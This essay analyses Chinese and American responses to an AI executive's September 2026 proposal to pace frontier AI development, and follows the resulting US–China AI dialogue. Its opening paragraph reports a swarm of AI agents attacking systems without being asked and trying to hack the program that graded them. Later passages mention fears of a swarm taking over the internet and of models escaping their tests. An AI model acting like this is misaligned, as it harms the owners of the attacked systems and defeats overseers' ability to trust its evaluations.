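Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed the slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

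His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it follows its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
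3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei calls this "pacing". He wants companies to take long enough to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He says pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

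Amodei warned that America's ability to slow down "will be limited by the lead" its companies have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. To protect that lead, he supported restrictions on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against model theft, and action against unauthorised distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

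Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably.

### How Beijing answered

China's Foreign Ministry responded on 14 September. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance, according to Global Times, a nationalistic state newspaper. He called for open and inclusive development of AI, but his reported answer did not address how fast companies should develop it.

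State media were harsher. The *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War script" that hid measures for containing China behind a plea for safety (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026, *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*). *China Daily* criticised Americans for treating AI as a winner-take-all contest. Editorials in both papers accused Amodei of wanting to hold Chinese companies back with export controls and then use the lead to build a global safety regime without China. This summary of his plan is hostile, but the claim about export controls is close to what he wrote. The claim about excluding China is less fair, because his third step involves coordinating with authoritarian governments.

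A later Global Times article shows how little these attacks had to do with the pace of AI development. It quotes Chinese experts who condemned American executives for wanting to slow down and American officials for refusing to, because, they argued, both groups wanted to contain China. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua thought the companies were bluffing and said, "No company will actually slow down." Since the experts objected to both positions, their criticism doesn't establish whether they thought China should slow down.

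Foreign readers sometimes gave these attacks more authority than they had. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, wrote that Xi himself had called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Sheehan and Zhuang trace nearly the same phrase to the Global Times. The Global Times is a state outlet and Beijing probably welcomed the attack, but an editorial does not commit the leadership. Xi's public remarks that month were milder. On his visit to Washington, he said that China and the United States had "the capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*.

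Opinion outside the government was more mixed. Sheehan and Zhuang reviewed Chinese technology and business media and spoke to people who work on AI policy. Much of the coverage simply reported which American executives supported pacing. Many of the sceptics doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown was feasible. Some influential members of the policy community told Sheehan and Zhuang that they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in pacing as one response. Sheehan and Zhuang describe the general mood as scepticism rather than rejection, but say the wider community is "in no way embracing pacing".

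That study is the best available evidence on Chinese opinion, but people who talk to researchers from an American think tank about AI safety are probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues are. They may also tell foreigners things they would not write in a memo to a minister. The finding makes it hard to argue that everyone in Chinese AI policy dismisses the danger, but it is weaker evidence of what the leadership would do.

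Some critics outside China also doubt Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed rules for everyone. Karpf thinks an unregulated race would lead to the worst outcomes, and wants someone other than the companies to set the pace. He shares some of Ma's suspicion of Amodei, but wants more restraint on AI companies.

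Analysts interviewed by the *Guardian* differed on how much room there was for agreement. According to a summary of the article by Enikos, a Greek news site, Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said China was certainly not open to a slowdown on American companies' terms, because it saw such calls as an attempt to lock in America's lead. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI thought the Chinese government and Amodei had more in common than people assumed. He had just read the third AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 published two days after the essay and which warns of some of the same dangers.

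Both could be right. Beijing may agree with Amodei about what could go wrong and still object to who would gain from his remedy.

### How Washington answered

President Trump also rejected a slowdown. He reportedly reasoned that "whoever wins AI wins", and he called the fear that AI could wipe out humanity a fraud. *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Axios, 2026) reported his answer to calls for regulation. On 26 September, the day after Xi's visit ended, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported.

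Other senior Republicans took a similar position. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that America would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that laboratories should be accountable for what they create, but that staying ahead of China was important. Reuters reported both remarks, and Chinese state media then quoted them as proof of American hostility.

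A slowdown would have needed more than Washington's approval, as Anton Leicht and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment discuss in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026). Leicht wanted the government to remove legal barriers to coordination and turn any industry agreement into law, so that no company could defect. He saw little prospect of this from Trump or Congress. Some people thought the president could even use antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, to stop the companies from coordinating.

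Instead, the administration offered a voluntary agreement. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Those measures resemble Amodei's first step, but none of them limits how fast a company may develop its models. A company that broke its promise would face no legal penalty.

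Amodei welcomed the accord but kept asking for a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed legislation with provisions that included "speed limits" on self-improving AI. He still rejected a full stop or pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

### Was Beijing refusing to slow down?

No American official had offered China a deal to slow down. Amodei runs a private company, and his own government rejected his plan. Guo was commenting on an essay at a press conference. A government loses nothing by dismissing an essay, so China's response is weaker evidence of its tolerance for AI risk than a refusal in negotiations would be.

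Suppose, however, that Beijing's answer would have been the same at the table. It still would not show how much risk China tolerates. The rule that a restraint is worth accepting when its cost *c* is less than the expected harm it prevents, Δp × L, needs two more quantities here: how confident Beijing is that American companies would really slow down, *q*, and the extra cost to China of slowing down while under tighter chip controls, *m*. Beijing should agree when:

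q × Δp × L > c + m

In an invented example, the slowdown costs China 1 trillion yuan, the chip controls add another 3 trillion, and Beijing sees a 25% chance that the Americans will keep their word. Beijing should then refuse unless it values the reduction in risk at more than 16 trillion yuan. If the proposal had no measures against China and Beijing fully trusted the Americans, the threshold would be 1 trillion yuan. Refusing this second proposal would be much stronger evidence of Beijing's tolerance for risk.

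A rough comparison with earlier in 2026 suggests that the China measures in Amodei's essay did affect the Chinese government's response. Sheehan and Zhuang note that in June and July, Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies said that safety might require a slower pace. Some mainstream Chinese media covered their statements, but the government did not respond officially. It responded within two days to Amodei's essay, which named the Chinese Communist Party and called for tighter controls. Sheehan and Zhuang think the Party will always answer an attack on itself before it considers the policy proposed alongside it.

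The comparison is far from perfect, because the September essay was more detailed, attracted much more attention and came less than two weeks before a summit, so reporters had more reason to ask about it. Official silence in July also did not amount to agreement. Still, if the Chinese government objected mainly to slowing down, one might expect at least one official to have said so that summer.

The distrust also has a factual basis. A Chinese planner would not need to believe in an American conspiracy to conclude that pacing could hurt China.

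He could reach that conclusion from an American analysis. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models, methods and published ideas. If American companies held back each new model for six more months of safety tests, Chinese companies would have to wait six more months to learn from it, so the gap might stay the same or even grow.

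TC260 had just warned about self-improving AI and models that escape their tests, so Beijing knew about these risks, and distrust would not fully excuse it for continuing at full speed. Singer expects Beijing's position to change if Chinese companies find evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. If they find such evidence and Beijing's position stays the same, geopolitics will be a less convincing explanation for that position.

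### Does Washington deserve the same allowance?

The US government can also say that it distrusts China. Sheehan told Thompson that the two countries are in something like a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer to slow down together. Suppose a joint slowdown is worth 3 points to each country and a joint race is worth 1. If only one country races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each government will then race, since racing earns it 4 instead of 3 if the other slows down, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. An observer who saw only the racing could not tell that both governments wanted the joint slowdown.

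ChinaTalk's estimates weaken this defence for the United States. If America could slow down and keep most of its lead, slowing alone might be worth 2 points instead of 0, which is more than the 1 point from a joint race. Washington would then no longer have to race just because China did. The estimates therefore make Washington's fear of pacing less reasonable, while also giving Beijing more reason to be suspicious of it. But they are only one set of estimates, and they imply that some versions of pacing, such as limits on computing power, would reduce America's lead. American officials may also not believe them.

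Washington's refusal is stronger evidence of its priorities than Beijing's is. The request came from America's own companies, which know more about their models than anyone else does and had commercial reasons to keep going. It included no measures against the United States. The US government could also have acted on the part that did not need Chinese cooperation, by protecting the companies from antitrust suits or requiring outside evaluators.

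If Trump really thinks the danger of extinction is a fraud, his opposition to controls on AI is not evidence of risk tolerance, because he is not accepting a risk he recognises. But he has not been consistent. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November he called the technology "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", and said "we have to be careful", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the same period he opposed anything that would "control or stifle" it. Bessent has named AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of biological weapons as possible topics for talks with China, so at least part of the administration recognises the danger.

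A cleaner test of tolerance for AI risk would ask both governments to accept the same restraint, one requiring little of either, with no export controls attached and a way for each to check the other's compliance. An agreement to report serious AI incidents comes fairly close, and the two governments began discussing one the same month Amodei's essay appeared.

### The US–China dialogue

Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent held the first AI dialogue during trade talks in New York and Washington on 20–23 September, according to China's Commerce Ministry (2026) in *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果*. They agreed to meet again by the end of November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Trump and Xi endorsed the plan during Xi's visit, which ended on 25 September.

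Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) calls the two governments' talks a dialogue on AI, while the White House calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Trump claimed that Xi liked the new term. China's Foreign Ministry replied only that China "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Before the summit, Trump had also said that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, but Xi said nothing in public that went that far.

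Beijing was much warmer about the dialogue than about the essay, but neither Guo nor Foreign Minister Wang Yi mentioned slowing down when discussing it. On 28 September Guo, who had complained of fear-mongering two weeks earlier, called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI governance, as Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports. On 13 November Wang asked for more dialogue and cooperation on AI and opposed turning everything into a security issue, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026).

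Each side has indicated what it wants to discuss:

| Topic | American side | Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Exchange methods for testing advanced models before release | Agree first on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control |
| Incidents | A direct channel for swift warnings | Rules on what to report, how quickly, and what happens if a country does not |
| Human control | Keep human judgment in command | Keep AI under human control |
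| Other countries | Keep dangerous capabilities from non-state groups | Give more countries a voice, with a central role for the UN |

The American column draws on Bessent's remarks, including a speech on 10 November that *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes at length. Much of the Chinese column comes from 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a state-media account that spoke to people involved in the negotiations. Its coverage is not an official agenda, but it goes further on incidents than anything Bessent has said in public, because it calls for consequences for a government that fails to report them.

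By mid-November the channel was still mostly a plan. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff it, which incidents would count or what either side should do after a warning. It cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

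Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that no significant military operation should go ahead on an AI's decision alone. No written statement includes this agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, notes that the Chinese account of the meeting mentions keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems. Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise about nuclear weapons in 2024. Nobody has explained whether the agreement Bessent described would require a commander to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

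The talks continued despite new American measures against China. That month Washington tightened its chip rules and began to restrict Chinese companies' use of rented data centres abroad. Analysts had expected those centres to supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* reports that Beijing warned of countermeasures but extended its suspension of export curbs on critical minerals. So export controls do not stop Beijing from discussing AI risk. They may well stop it from agreeing to slow down, which would require a much greater sacrifice than talking does.

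United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed 27 November for the second round. It is unclear whether they met that day or what they agreed. Trump and Xi were also due to meet in December at the G20 summit in Florida.

Three days before the planned round, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri published *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) in the Chinese business magazine Caixin. The article proposed that the two governments discuss a harder topic, what developers must do before they release a system. A common duty of that kind would test the governments better than Amodei's essay did, because it would bind American and Chinese companies alike and neither government would have to give up its place in the race to accept it.
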